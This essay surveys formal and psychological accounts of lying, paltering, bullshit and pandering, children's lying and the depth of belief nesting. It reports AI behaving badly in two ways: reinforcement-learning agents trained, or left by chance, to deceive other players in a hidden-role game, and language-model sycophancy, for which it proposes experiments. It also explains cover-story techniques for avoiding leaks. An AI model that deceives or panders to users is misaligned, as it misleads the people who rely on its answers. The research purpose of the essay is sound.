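- (B Jones (B Pratt F)): Jones thinks Pratt believes that Smith flattered Bartleby.
- (B Jones (B Pratt P)): Jones thinks Pratt believes that Smith earned the promotion.
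- (B Jones (B Pratt (B Jones (F implies not(P))))): Jones thinks Pratt expects him to infer favouritism from flattery.
- (B Jones (G Pratt (B Jones not(P)))): Jones thinks Pratt wants him to believe it was favouritism.

The last entry is the same as in the three-model picture of a lie, but this is paltering because Pratt believes what he actually said.

T causes a further problem because some people palter to avoid lying. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She truthfully answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, but she went on a date with him the night before. If Mary would have confessed rather than lie outright, she ranks T above her goal of hiding the date. Nothing then defeats T, and FIDE finds no ulterior motive even though she is deliberately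 misleading John.

Grice also had maxims that tell speakers to be relevant and to give as much information as the conversation needs. Mary's answer breaks the second, because John asked whether she had seen Valentino and she didn't tell him. Isaac and Bridewell mention a taxonomy by Gupta, Sakamoto and Ortony, *Telling it like it isn't*, that includes violations of maxims other than truthfulness. They ask how much FIDE would gain from adding more maxims to its ethical goals. Adding informativeness would at least let FIDE classify Mary, who puts hiding the date above being informative but not above being truthful.

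### What does a bullshitter want?

A liar who wants to be believed has a particular goal about the listener's beliefs, and a panderer has a particular belief about what the listener thinks or wants. A machine can look for either pattern. Isaac and Bridewell concede that bullshit has no such pattern. They can say only that the bullshitter doesn't know whether his statement is true and has some goal that defeats T, such as seeming clever, winning an argument or filling a silence.

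Deck (2023), in *Bullshit, Pragmatic Deception, and Natural Language Processing*, proposes that liars deceive about content while bullshitters deceive about their goals. This suggests a pattern that FIDE could represent, (B Jones (G Pratt (B Jones (G Pratt T)))), which means that Jones thinks Pratt wants him to believe that Pratt is trying to tell the truth. But an ordinary liar wants to seem truthful too, so the pattern would not distinguish bullshitters from liars. Jones still has to find out whether Pratt knows why Smith got the job, which he can't learn from Pratt's goals.

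Deck also argues that fact-checking bullshitters is pointless, because what they assert typically doesn't depend on the facts. Jones can still use a fact-check to decide whether to believe a particular claim, but he will learn little from it about Pratt, who would have been just as happy to say the opposite.

### Is politeness an ulterior motive?

In another of Bridewell and Isaac's examples, Will asks his friend Alistair whether he is a great singer, and Alistair tells him he is the best. Will then auditions for *American Idol*, where the judges laugh until they cry. If Alistair otherwise has good taste in music, Will's best explanation for the praise is that Alistair was being polite.

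Under the 2014 scheme, Alistair lied if his wish to be supportive is an ordinary goal, because he said something he didn't believe and the wish outranked T. In the later essay *Reasoning About Deceit*, Bridewell and Isaac treat politeness as a standing norm of conversation, alongside truthfulness, brevity and relevance. Speakers try to satisfy as many of these norms as they can, and sometimes violate one to satisfy another. "Deception proper" occurs only when a goal from outside the norms outranks them, as when the salesman cares more about selling the car than about being truthful.

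This fits the common feeling that Alistair and the salesman are different, but it means the table misclassifies Alistair. He knows that Will can't sing and now has no ulterior motive, so the verdict is that he misspoke, even though he said exactly what he meant to say. The table would need another verdict for statements in which one norm overrides another.

Politeness and pandering are also hard to tell apart. When Alistair told Will what he wanted to hear, he was being polite if he did it out of friendship, and pandering if he did it to make Will like him more. Most friends have some of both motives, and a robot could not easily tell from a single compliment which was stronger.

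For some purposes it doesn't need to. Either way, Will should doubt his singing ability before he auditions. The motive matters more when he decides whether to believe Alistair about other things. Alistair is still a good source on train times if he was only being polite, but a panderer may agree with whatever Will already believes about them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes white lies from polite untruths by what the speaker wants the listener to believe. A servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home", expecting him to understand that she doesn't want to see him, is using a code and deceives nobody. A husband who tells his wife that her new dress looks good, though he thinks it is ugly and too tight, is telling a white lie because he wants her to believe him. By this test, Alistair told a white lie if he expected Will to believe the compliment,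 even if his reasons were kind.

### Must a liar want to be believed?

The traditional definition of lying, according to Mahon's survey, is to make a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it is true. Philosophers have disputed all four of its conditions (the statement, the speaker's belief that it is false, the addressee, and the intent to be believed). Sakama (2011), in *Logical Definitions of Lying*, translated twelve definitions from the survey into formal logic to compare them.

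Under the traditional definition's condition about the other person, nobody can lie to something he believes is not a person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives robots, goldfish and dogs as examples. Someone can still lie to a bank by giving false answers to a cash machine, because the machine only passes the lie on to people. So if the patient knew he was talking to a robot and thought it was just a machine, his false claim of an allergy would be a lie only if the robot was an intermediary for the hospital's staff. Some critics reject the condition for this kind of reason. FIDE has no such condition, and adding one wouldn't help a robot, since a false allergy can lead it to the wrong treatment whatever the patient thinks it is.

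The sharpest dispute is over whether lying requires an intent to deceive. The philosopher Thomas Carson describes a witness who gives false testimony about a violent criminal because he is afraid of retaliation. The evidence against the defendant is strong, and the witness neither expects nor intends anyone to believe him. Carson says the witness is lying, although the traditional definition implies that he isn't. Under FIDE he is also lying, because he contradicts his own belief and his goal of staying safe defeats T.

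Some of Carson's critics argue that the witness does intend to deceive, and others that testimony given under threat of death is not a genuine assertion. Isaac and Bridewell avoid this dispute by leaving the intention to deceive out of their definition. They treat it as one possible ulterior motive, which usually follows from a more important one. For example, the Vicodin patient wants the physician to believe he has a headache because he wants to get high or sell the drug.

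FIDE also works better than the traditional definition when the speaker wants to mislead someone he isn't addressing, or wants to mislead his listener about something other than the content of his words. Suppose two criminals know that the FBI is listening to their telephone call, and one tells the other a false time for a pick-up. The traditional definition doesn't count this as a lie to the FBI, because he isn't addressing the agents. In another of the survey's cases, a crime boss suspects that his henchman is an informant and tells him that there are no informants in the organisation. The boss wants the henchman to think that the boss believes this. He doesn't need the henchman to believe it too, since an informant would know better. The traditional definition therefore doesn't count him as lying, and some philosophers have widened it to include him. FIDE counts both men as liars without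 any change.

But because FIDE leaves out intent, it wrongly counts some ironic statements as lies. In Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar*, Mark Antony tells the Roman crowd that Brutus is an honourable man. He doesn't believe it, and his goal of turning the crowd against Brutus outranks T, so he meets both of FIDE's conditions for a lie. But he wants the crowd to understand the opposite of what he says. The traditional definition correctly excludes him because he doesn't intend anyone to believe his words.

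The same case was a problem for the philosopher Don Fallis, who had defined lying as saying what you believe is false while believing that Grice's norm against doing so is in effect. That definition is close to FIDE without the ulterior motive. After critics raised counterexamples, Fallis proposed that a liar must intend to communicate something false by what he says. This condition excludes Antony but still counts the frightened witness as a liar, because on Fallis's view the witness wants the court to take his words at face value for the purposes of the trial. FIDE could adopt the same condition, but it would need separate entries for what a speaker literally says and what he communicates, as it did for paltering.

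The definitions also differ on bullshit. A bullshitter isn't lying in the traditional sense, because he doesn't believe that his statement is false. For Carson, a speaker lies if he vouches for something false that he doesn't believe to be true. If Pratt implicitly guarantees his story about Smith without any idea whether it is true, he is a liar under Carson's definition only if Smith earned the promotion. Under FIDE, he is bullshitting whether Smith earned it or not.

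### Dishonesty in formal logic

Sakama, Caminada and Herzig's *A logical account of lying* (2010) analyses lies in modal logic, a formal language with operators for mental states such as belief. It divides lies by the liar's intention, for instance into offensive and defensive ones. Isaac and Bridewell say it also defines bullshit and paltering, but calls paltering "deception". They object that this analysis depends on the disputed condition that a liar intends the hearer to believe him.

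The successor paper, Sakama, Caminada and Herzig (2014), in *A Formal Account of Dishonesty*, has three operators. For agents a and b and a sentence σ, Bₐσ means that a believes σ, Iₐσ that a intends σ, and Cₐᵦσ that a communicates σ to b. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". Sincere communication is then

Cₐᵦσ ∧ Bₐσ,

which means that a communicates σ to b and believes it. To express the most common definition of a lie, one replaces a's belief in σ with a belief that σ is false and adds the intention that b believe it:

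Cₐᵦσ ∧ Bₐ¬σ ∧ IₐBᵦσ.

If a is Pratt, b is Jones and σ is not(P), the formula means that Pratt tells Jones that Smith didn't earn the promotion, believes that he did, and intends Jones to believe that he didn't. The last two parts match FIDE's three-model picture of a lie, except that the formula describes what Pratt is doing, while FIDE describes what Jones thinks Pratt is doing, which may be wrong.

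The two systems share some idealisations. In the logic, an agent who doesn't believe something always knows that he doesn't, much as FIDE's ignorant agents always know they are ignorant. Agents also believe that everyone else follows the same logic, just as FIDE gives all agents the same inference rules.

Sakama and colleagues' four categories from 2014 are lies, bullshit, half-truths and withholding information. FIDE's table has no row for withholding because it starts from something the speaker has said, so it would not cover a patient who keeps quiet about the Vicodin he got from another hospital yesterday. Sakama and colleagues' categories do not include pandering, which Isaac and Bridewell separate from other dishonest speech by its motive.

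Simpler definitions classify some of the same remarks differently. Caminada, in *Truth, Lies and BS*, defines a lie in its most basic form as saying something one knows to be untrue. In the logic he uses, people can know only what is true, so the prisoner in Sartre's story, who accidentally gives away his comrade's real hiding place, has not lied. The traditional definition and FIDE both count him as a liar because he believed what he said was false.

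Caminada defines bullshit as making statements about things one has no proper knowledge of. People often do this to appear knowledgeable, but his definition doesn't require any particular motive. It therefore covers Pratt even when he is only trying to get information, a case that Isaac and Bridewell class as innocent ignorance. Caminada's broader category is enough for Jones to decide whether to rely on what Pratt says about Smith, since Pratt doesn't know the truth whatever his motive. But to decide whether to explain why Smith got the job, Jones also needs to know whether Pratt cares about the answer.

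## How much nesting do lying and pandering need?

To lie to Jones about Smith's promotion at the water cooler, Pratt needs the goal that Jones believe not(P). Pratt's own goal doesn't count as a level, so he attributes only one mental state to Jones, which is a first-order attribution. To recognise what Pratt is doing, Jones has to think that Pratt wants Jones to believe not(P), which is second-order. A listener representing a speaker's whole plan always needs one more level than the speaker.

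How many levels the speaker needs depends on what he is trying to do.

### From a bare denial to a double bluff

A child may be able to deny something without attributing beliefs to anyone. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues retell the story of Charles Darwin's son, who tried to deceive his father about a stained pinafore at the age of two years and eight months. A child that young may have learned only that "no" sometimes keeps him out of trouble, and he may not be trying to mislead anyone. In *It takes one to know one*, Yeter, Kooi and colleagues mention the suggestion that a small child who answers "no" to "Did you peek?" may mean that he wishes he hadn't. If the child knows what he did and wants to escape punishment, FIDE counts his denial as a lie. The traditional definition counts it only if he also intends his father to believe him, which requires him to understand that his father can hold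 a belief different from his own.

If Pratt wants Jones to believe him, it helps to know what Jones already believes. Pratt can build on Jones having seen Smith carrying Bartleby's golf clubs, but he needs a different story if Jones wrote Smith's last appraisal. These beliefs add entries to Pratt's model of Jones, but each is still first-order, so fitting a lie to its listener takes no deeper nesting than wanting the listener to believe it. Mareike Klafka found in her dissertation that four-year-olds adapt their lies to what the listener knows, at about the age when children begin to pass the hidden-chocolate test.

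Some liars try to change what the listener believes about them. In an example from van Ditmarsch and colleagues, Alice and Carol both know that Bob isn't a spy, but neither knows that the other knows. Alice tells Carol that Bob is a spy. Carol doesn't believe it, but she now believes that Alice does. If Alice wanted that, she had a second-order goal, and her lie succeeded even though Carol was never wrong about Bob.

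Keeping up a lie under questioning is harder, because a liar can give himself away without contradicting himself. In a story that Yeter and colleagues told to children, a mother finds a half-eaten apple in her bed and asks her two sons who put something there. Peter says he didn't put anything in her bed. Tom says he didn't put an apple in her bed. Tom's answer is consistent with everything else he has said, but his mother never mentioned an apple. Psychologists call it semantic leakage when a liar reveals something he could not have known if he were telling the truth.

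A program that checked its statements only for contradictions would make Tom's mistake. It could avoid this by keeping a separate store of what it would know if its cover story were true, and answering every question from that store. This store is like the sceptical physician's nested model, except that the liar models himself as he wants the listener to see him.

Even this store can fail if Peter has secretly told an innocent Tom about the apple. Tom then knows what was in the bed, but he will look guilty if he mentions it, because his mother doesn't know that anyone told him. To avoid looking guilty, he has to track what she believes about his knowledge, which is a second-order attribution. A guilty Tom must do the same to be sure which details are safe to mention.

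In a double bluff, the speaker tells the truth and expects the listener to disbelieve it. Pavel, in the joke about the train from Moscow, supposedly says he is going to Pinsk so that Trofim will think he is going to Minsk. If Pavel has only noticed that Trofim always believes the opposite of what he hears, he can predict Trofim's belief with a first-order attribution. If he also represents why Trofim will disbelieve him, he has to think that Trofim believes that Pavel wants Trofim to believe something false, a thought with three attributed states. Trofim needs a fourth to see through the bluff. Premack and Woodruff guessed that people become uncomfortable at about this depth, and the joke is hard to follow on a first hearing.

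### Two analyses of pandering

In FIDE's table, Pratt was a possible panderer whenever he thought Jones already believed in favouritism. This is the simpler of Isaac and Bridewell's two analyses, and it requires only a first-order belief about Jones.

Their deeper analysis starts from the phrase "what the listener wants to hear". Isaac and Bridewell suggest that it plausibly means what the listener wants the speaker to believe. If Jones thinks Pratt is pandering in this sense, his thought is

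(B Jones (B Pratt (G Jones (B Pratt not(P))))).

Jones believes that Pratt believes that Jones wants Pratt to believe not(P). Isaac and Bridewell call this a quaternary structure because it has four layers. If we don't count Jones's own belief, the structure is third-order for Jones and second-order for Pratt.

One example of pandering is a politician who says "Michigan has beautiful trees" at a fundraising rally in Detroit. He is pandering if he says this because he thinks the people at the rally want him to believe that the trees are beautiful. It doesn't matter whether he likes the trees, whether the people at the rally like them, or whether he thinks they do. If he happens to love the trees, he is still pandering, but his statement is sincere and he satisfies the norm of truthfulness by accident.

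The two analyses give different results whenever people want to hear something they don't believe. Suppose Will suspects that he sings badly but longs for his friend Alistair to think he is wonderful. If Alistair praises him to win favour, this is pandering under the deeper analysis but not under the simpler one, since Alistair thinks Will believes the opposite. The results can also differ when a politician tells voters that their taxes must rise, because they may agree and still hate to hear it. If he misjudges his audience and says it to please them, the simpler analysis requires only that he believes they agree, while the deeper one requires that he thought they wanted him to agree. In both cases, the deeper analysis is closer to the ordinary meaning of "pandering".

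Pandering may need less nesting than that. A restaurant customer can enjoy a waiter's compliments while knowing that the waiter says the same to everyone. Because the customer doesn't care what the waiter believes, the waiter needs only a first-order attribution, that the customer wants a compliment. The politician in Detroit may not need even that. If he has given the speech in forty states and kept the lines that got applause, he can praise the local trees without thinking about what anyone believes or wants.

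Knowing what a listener wants can also help a liar be believed. In *People use theory of mind to craft lies exploiting audience desires*, Berke, Sterling and colleagues (2025) propose that people expect others to be wishful thinkers, whose desires influence their beliefs, and choose their lies accordingly. Their computational model of this idea quantitatively captured how people lied in a new task, both across the whole group and for individual participants.

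On this account, a salesman who sees that a buyer loves a car will expect the buyer to believe a lie about its engine. The salesman attributes to the buyer a desire that the engine be sound, and predicts from this desire that the buyer will believe it is. Both attributions are first-order, so the liar in Berke and colleagues' model is doing something simpler than the panderer in the deeper analysis, although both tell people what they want to hear. The liar also needs to be believed, whereas a panderer may need only to be liked. The model's fit doesn't prove that people reason this way each time, because someone who had learned that people readily believe good news would often choose the same lies.

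The table gives the minimum nesting for each act, with Pratt speaking to Jones. Q and R stand for any other statements. The last column is for a listener who represents the speaker's whole plan.

| Act | What Pratt has to represent | Order for Pratt | Order for Jones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare denial | Nothing about Jones | zero | first |
| Lie meant to be believed | Jones will believe not(P) | first | second |
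| Lie fitted to Jones's beliefs | Jones already believes Q | first | second |
| Lie fitted to Jones's desires | Jones wants Q to be true | first | second |
| Lie kept up under questioning | Jones believes that Pratt doesn't know R | second | third |
| Double bluff, with the reason for Jones's disbelief | Jones believes that Pratt wants him to believe something false | third | fourth |
| Pandering, simpler analysis | Jones believes not(P) | first | second |
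| Pandering, deeper analysis | Jones wants Pratt to believe not(P) | second | third |

### Children who lie and children who keep it up

If these counts are right, children should be able to tell lies before they can keep them up. In one test of this, an experimenter asks a child to guess what a toy is, forbids peeking and leaves the room. Most children peek. The experimenter comes back, asks whether they did, and then asks what they think the toy is. Yeter and colleagues report that many children deny having peeked, and that those younger than five often go on to name the toy correctly. Between six and eight, children get better at hiding what they know.

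In *Lying in the Elementary School Years*, Talwar, Gordon and Lee (2007) left 172 children aged six to eleven alone with the answer to a trivia question and told them not to look at it. Half of them looked. The children's ability to keep up a lie through follow-up questions was related to their understanding of second-order beliefs. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues cite the study for the claim that maintaining a lie requires second-order theory of mind. A correlation doesn't establish that requirement, and only about 86 of the children had looked and so had anything to hide.

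White lies follow a similar pattern. *Advanced theory of mind and children's prosocial lie-telling in middle childhood* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Williams and colleagues in which primary school children received a disappointing gift. Children who did better on second-order tasks were better at maintaining the polite lie that they liked it, but they were not significantly more likely to tell the lie in the first place. We would expect this if second-order reasoning matters mainly for the follow-up questions.

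Correlations don't show whether theory of mind helps children to lie or merely develops alongside lying. Ding and colleagues (2015) tested this in *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie* with three-year-olds who had been unable to lie. They randomly assigned the children to learn about either mental states or physical concepts (Association for Psychological Science, *Members in the Media*). The test was a game in which a child could keep a sticker by misleading the experimenter about where it was. Those taught about mental states began to deceive consistently, and the effect lasted more than a month.

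Gao and colleagues add that Ding's team repeated the game on six consecutive days after the training. The control group also lied more as the days went by, though always less than the other group. Practice alone can therefore teach some of this behaviour. A child who loses a sticker each time he points to the right place has a reason to point elsewhere, whether or not he thinks about what the experimenter believes. But practice doesn't explain the gap between the groups, since both played the same game.

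Gao and colleagues did a similar experiment with older children and polite lies. Before the lessons, they gave 115 children in a Chinese primary school a disappointing gift and set aside the 35 who lied about it. Of the rest, 66 completed the study, all aged nine or ten. The experimental group had four weekly forty-minute lessons on stories about a misunderstanding, persuasion, a double bluff and a joke. The lessons included questions about what one character thought another was thinking. The control group read stories about physical events. Two weeks after the lessons, the experimental group was more likely to tell the polite lie. After six months the difference had faded.

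Nine-year-olds can already lie, so the lessons probably made them think of the giver's feelings rather than teaching them a new ability. One student teacher taught the whole experimental group together and another taught the control group, so differences between the teachers could explain some of the result.

Gao and colleagues cite two meta-analyses from 2021, by Lee and Imuta and by Sai and colleagues, which both found that children with better theory of mind lie more, but that the effect is small. Lee and Imuta found effects of similar size for kind and selfish lies. A small average effect is compatible with the counts in the table. If a simple lie takes only a first-order attribution, most schoolchildren can already make one, and differences in theory of mind will explain little about which of them lie.

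Other factors also affect who lies. In *Interpretive Diversity Understanding, Parental Practices, and Contextual Factors*, Prodan, Moldovan and colleagues (2022) gave 196 children aged nine to eleven a trivia game in which they could cheat. Children who better understood how people construct their own interpretations were more likely to cheat and lie, as were children with rejecting parents.

Understanding other people's desires may matter more for early lying than the emphasis on false belief suggests. *A Longitudinal Study of the Relations Between Theory of Mind, Executive Function, and Lying in Children* followed children for about eight months. Those who understood that other people can want different things from themselves went on to lie more in a game with stickers. Understanding that other people may not know what they themselves know predicted lying only with marginal significance.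 In this game, children have an obvious reason to mislead the experimenter once they realise that the experimenter wants the stickers too.

Catching a leak seems to take less nesting than preventing one. Yeter and colleagues told the apple story to 128 Dutch-speaking children aged four to fourteen and asked who had put the apple in the bed. Overall, 73% named Tom and gave a reason that referred to his slip. Only one of the four five-year-olds did so, but every child aged twelve or older did.

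The children also heard the story of the chocolate that moves from a drawer to a toy box to a TV stand. Children who could explain the right answer to its first-order question had about three times the odds of explaining Tom's slip, after the researchers controlled for age. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.03 to 8.85, so the true effect could be very small or very large. Being able to explain the second-order answer did not independently predict success.

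This fits the structure of the story. The listener only has to notice that Tom knows about the apple and that nobody told him, which requires attributing one mental state, whereas Tom would have needed to consider what his mother thought he knew. Yeter and colleagues suggest another possibility: second-order reasoning does contribute, but explaining it also takes verbal skill, which would make the measurement less clear. Only 21 children failed to explain the first-order answer, so one of the groups being compared is small.

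### Does deeper nesting pay?

A speaker could keep adding levels, and researchers can test whether this helps by building artificial agents with different numbers of them. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij did this with simulations in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (2013). *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) summarises the result: agents with first-order and second-order theory of mind outperformed opponents with shallower theory of mind, but deeper levels brought limited benefit.

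One plausible reason is that extra levels soon stop producing new moves. Suppose Maxi knows that his chocolate is in the blue box and a rival asks him where it is. If the rival trusts him, Maxi should say "green". If the rival expects a lie, he should say "blue". If the rival expects a double bluff, he should say "green" again, so the third case takes more reasoning than the first but leads to the same answer. Maxi needs to know how many levels deep this rival reasons. If he wrongly thinks a trusting rival expects a lie, he will tell the truth and lose his chocolate.

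Errors also accumulate, because the guess at each level depends on the guesses below it. If each of three guesses is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, all three are right about half the time.

Aitchison and colleagues assumed the second-order limit and built a game around it, so their results don't test whether a third level would help. In the main version, four blue soldiers know where a general is, and at least two of them have to drag him to the edge of the map. One red soldier has to find and shoot the general, and one green player only harvests trees. The blue players can't see anyone else's team, but the red soldier can. Nobody can talk, so the red soldier can deceive the others only through his actions.

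Aitchison and colleagues rewarded some red soldiers for misleading behaviour. Before the reward can be calculated, the red soldier has to estimate what a blue soldier thinks he has seen, and how likely a player of each team would be to act as he did in that position. The ratio

ρ = π\*(a | h) / Σ π_z(a | h) P(z)

then gives the factor by which his action a should change the blue soldier's belief that he is red. Here h is his estimate of what the blue soldier thinks he has seen. π\*(a | h) is the probability that a red player would do a, and π_z(a | h) is the same for a player with role z. P(z) is the probability he thinks the blue soldier now gives to his having role z, and the sum runs over the three roles. The bonus is −log ρ, so it is positive when the action makes him look less red.

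Suppose a blue soldier judges strangers only by how many players have each color. Of the five others, one is red, one green and three blue, so he gives any stranger a 0.2 probability of being red. If the red soldier shoots, which a red player would do in this position with probability 0.8 and the others with probability 0.1, ρ is 0.8/0.24, or about 3.3. The blue soldier's suspicion rises from 0.2 to 0.67, and the bonus is about −1.2. If the red soldier walks up to a tree instead, which a green player would do with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.1, ρ is 0.5. Suspicion falls to 0.1, and the bonus is about +0.7.

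The second level matters because the same shot can mean different things depending on what the blue soldier knows. If he knows that the red soldier can see the general, a shot in that direction gives him away. If he doesn't know that the general is there, it may not.

The bonus made red soldiers harder to identify. At the end of training, blue players gave an average probability of 0.617 to other players' true roles when they faced rewarded deceivers, compared with 0.707 otherwise. Aitchison and colleagues point out that a blue player that ignored its observations and relied only on the numbers of players would score 0.659. The deceived players scored lower than that, but the margin of error on 0.617 was 0.08, so they may have done no worse.

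Better deception improved red's score in the game only slightly. A red soldier gets −10 if blue rescues the general, 5 if time runs out and 10 if he kills the general. The bonus raised red's average score from −8.71 to −7.21, so he still lost more than four games out of five. Blue took longer to learn to win against deceivers but ended up with the same results. Without the bonus, red never learned to deceive, so either deception did not help him much in this game or it was hard to discover.

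Even this modest gain depended on favourable conditions. During training, each agent could check its guesses about the others' beliefs against their actual predictions, which a robot talking to a patient cannot do. The reward was also calculated on the assumption that every opponent revised beliefs by Bayes' rule and knew how each role tends to play.

Surprisingly, the green player became steadily more deceptive after an honest start, although Aitchison and colleagues never rewarded it for deceiving. They suspect that red learned to pass for green, that blue responded by attacking green players, and that green then survived by not looking green. If so, this was a small arms race in which a player learned to deceive from the score alone.

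The red soldiers didn't need their nested estimates after training either. Aitchison and colleagues kept these in a separate module, used only to calculate the bonus, which they could then discard. Second-order attribution shaped the soldiers' behaviour during training, but the trained soldiers chose their actions from what they saw and remembered, without explicitly estimating anyone's beliefs.

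Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also note that second-order reasoning remains effortful for adults, and describe an experiment in which liars had more trouble than truth tellers telling their stories in reverse order. A machine may not have this limitation. They also report Sarkadi's 2018 warning that programmers could give artificial agents more levels than the two people usually need to maintain and detect lies, and that these agents might outsmart human interrogators. If the benefits beyond the second level are small, a machine's perfect memory for its own cover story may help it more than a third or fourth level would.

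### Is sycophancy pandering?

Language models often agree with their users' opinions and overpraise their work. This tendency, called sycophancy, looks like pandering. A model may represent what the user believes or wants to hear and choose its answer to match. But developers train these models partly on people's approval of their answers, and people like agreement and praise. Training could therefore produce a habit of agreeing without any such representation, much as applause could teach the politician to mention the trees.

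Both explanations are plausible. Models could learn to represent a user's beliefs because they learn from vast amounts of human conversation, in which what people say often depends on what their listeners think. But the red soldiers kept deceiving after they lost their explicit estimates of other players' beliefs, so behaviour alone isn't enough to show that a system models beliefs.

A high rate of agreement can't show which explanation is right, because both predict it. A better experiment would separate what the user believes from what the user wants. Researchers could show the model an essay that independent readers have judged to be poor, on behalf of two users who both say they wrote it. The first user thinks the essay is bad but wants the model to judge it good. The second thinks it is excellent but wants the model to judge it bad, perhaps because he has bet a friend that no machine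 can appreciate his writing.

| What drives the answer | User thinks the essay bad, wants admiration | User thinks the essay excellent, wants the model to find it faulty |
|---|---|---|
| The essay's quality | criticism | criticism |
| A habit of praising users' work | praise | praise |
| Pandering to what the user believes | criticism | praise |
| Pandering to what the user wants the model to think | praise | criticism |

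Each explanation predicts a different pair of answers. The researchers would have to repeat the test with many essays, including good ones, since a model might misjudge any one essay.

They would also have to keep the users from stating what they think and want, because a model could learn to respond to phrases such as "I'm proud of this" in the same way that it learned to praise in general. Suppose two users ask whether a company merger was a good idea, and neither gives an opinion. One has read only an optimistic early report, while the other has also read the later correction. A model that infers each user's beliefs from what they have read could lean towards that user's view, but a model that only echoes stated opinions could not.

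This test could still give a misleading result if the model just repeated the tone of whatever report the user mentioned. Researchers could check by telling the model that the first user was sent the optimistic report but never opened it. The same words would appear in the conversation, but the user would have no reason to believe them. If the model still leaned towards optimism, it would probably be reacting to the words rather than to the user's beliefs.

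Researchers could also search inside the model for a signal that tracks what the user believes, suppress it, and see whether the agreement stops. If the agreement continued, the model might still represent the user's beliefs, but its sycophancy would not depend on that signal. If the agreement stopped, they would need to check that they hadn't just damaged the model's ability to follow the conversation.

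The answer would matter to a user who wants an honest opinion of his essay. If the model praises whatever users claim to have written, he can avoid flattery by saying that a rival wrote it. But if the model works out what he wants it to think, it may criticize the essay harshly because he attributed it to a rival.

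## How can a robot keep nested beliefs up to date?

Jones could interpret Pratt's remark at the water cooler because he already had some idea of what Pratt believed. A robot that works among people has to form and revise such ideas too, because people's beliefs change as they see and hear things. It can do much of this with one rule about who saw what.

### The visibility rule

When something happens, the robot updates its own beliefs. It updates its model of another person, Anna, only if it thinks she saw the event too. Otherwise, her old belief stays in the model. This is enough for the hidden-chocolate test, since Maxi was out when his mother moved the chocolate.

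For second-order beliefs, the robot applies the rule twice. It adds an event to its model of what Anna thinks Ben believes only if it thinks that Anna saw the event and that Anna believes Ben saw it. Whether Ben really saw it makes no difference. People can be wrong about who is watching, so the robot has to record who can see whom separately in each model.

Suppose Anna puts a key in a drawer while Ben and a robot watch, and then leaves the room. She stops outside at a window, where the robot can see her but Ben can't. Ben moves the key to a box. When Anna comes back, he tells her that the key is still in the drawer. The table shows where the key is in each of the robot's models after each event.

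| Event | Robot believes | Anna believes | Ben believes | Anna believes that Ben believes | Ben believes that Anna believes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna puts the key in the drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| Anna leaves the room | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| Anna looks in through the window | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer | drawer |
| Ben moves the key | box | box | box | box | drawer |
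| Anna comes back | box | box | box | box | drawer |
| Ben tells her it is in the drawer | box | box | box | box | drawer |

When Anna stops at the window, nobody's belief about the key changes, but the robot records in its own beliefs and in its model of Anna that she can see Ben. In its model of Ben, she is still away and can see nothing. When Ben moves the key, the robot therefore updates every model except the one for what Ben thinks Anna believes.

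The last event is harder, because a person can hear a claim without believing it. Anna heard Ben, so the robot can record in every model that he said the key was in the drawer. But she doesn't believe him, because she saw him move the key. If she had walked past the window without seeing this, the robot would have had to judge whether she trusts him.

A robot with only first-order tracking can tell that Ben contradicted his own belief. If it also finds an ulterior motive, it can conclude that he is lying. It knows that Anna wasn't fooled, so it doesn't need to tell her where the key is.

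But a robot with only first-order tracking can't explain why Ben tried to deceive Anna. If it fills the gap by default ascription, it will assume that Ben knows what Anna knows, which makes his lie look pointless. With second-order tracking, the robot can infer that Ben expects Anna to believe him, because he thinks she still believes the key is in the drawer.

Suppose Anna now asks Ben, "Are you sure nobody moved it?" The first-order robot represents that Anna already knows where the key is. The second-order robot also tracks her belief that Ben knows, so it can consider that she may be testing his honesty. Her test makes most sense if she thinks Ben doesn't know she saw him. To represent that, the robot needs a third level, on which Anna believes that Ben believes that she believes the key is in the drawer.

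### How fast the models multiply

If there are n agents, including the robot, the robot needs a model of each of the other n−1. Each of those agents also has a view of n−1 others, and so on, so there are (n−1)^k models at depth k. With five agents, the robot needs 4 models at the first level, 16 at the second and 64 at the third.

The example with the key has three agents, so there are two first-order models and four second-order ones. The table leaves out what Anna thinks the robot believes and what Ben thinks the robot believes. A robot might well need the model of what Ben thinks it believes. Ben moved the key in front of the robot, so either he thought it wasn't paying attention or he didn't expect it to tell Anna.

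A robot rarely needs all these models at once. It can build them on demand, as ViewGen did, but it must keep a log of events and of who was watching each one. Otherwise, it will not be able to reconstruct what Ben thinks Anna believes when a remark of his makes that important.

### Nested stores and simulators

The most direct way to apply the visibility rule is to keep a separate store of beliefs for each agent. Cynthia Breazeal and colleagues did this with a physical robot in 2009. Dissing and Bolander explain in *Implementing Theory of Mind on a Robot Using Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2020) that the robot updated an agent's store only when it thought the agent could see the same thing the robot perceived. This let it solve first-order false-belief tasks. A designer could nest these stores to track higher-order beliefs, but all the robots and virtual agents of this kind that Dissing and Bolander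 surveyed tracked only first-order beliefs.

*BeliefNest* (Sagara, Terao and Iwahashi, 2025) replaces the stores with simulated worlds inside the video game Minecraft. One simulator holds the real scene. Each agent has another that holds the scene as that agent believes it to be, and the program can add more for what that agent thinks others believe. At each step, the program works out what each agent in a simulator can see from its position. It updates the visible things in that agent's beliefs, leaves the rest unchanged, passes the result down to the next simulator, and repeats the process there.

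In one of their scenes, a wall hides a red block from agent 2 and a blue block from agent 1, while both can see a green one. Agent 2 therefore sees the green and blue blocks, but agent 1 doesn't know about the blue one, so its simulator of agent 2's beliefs contains only the green block.

A simulator can also stop copying events from the level above and run on its own. The robot could then simulate Ben's next move in the world as Ben believes it to be, without changing its record of the real world.

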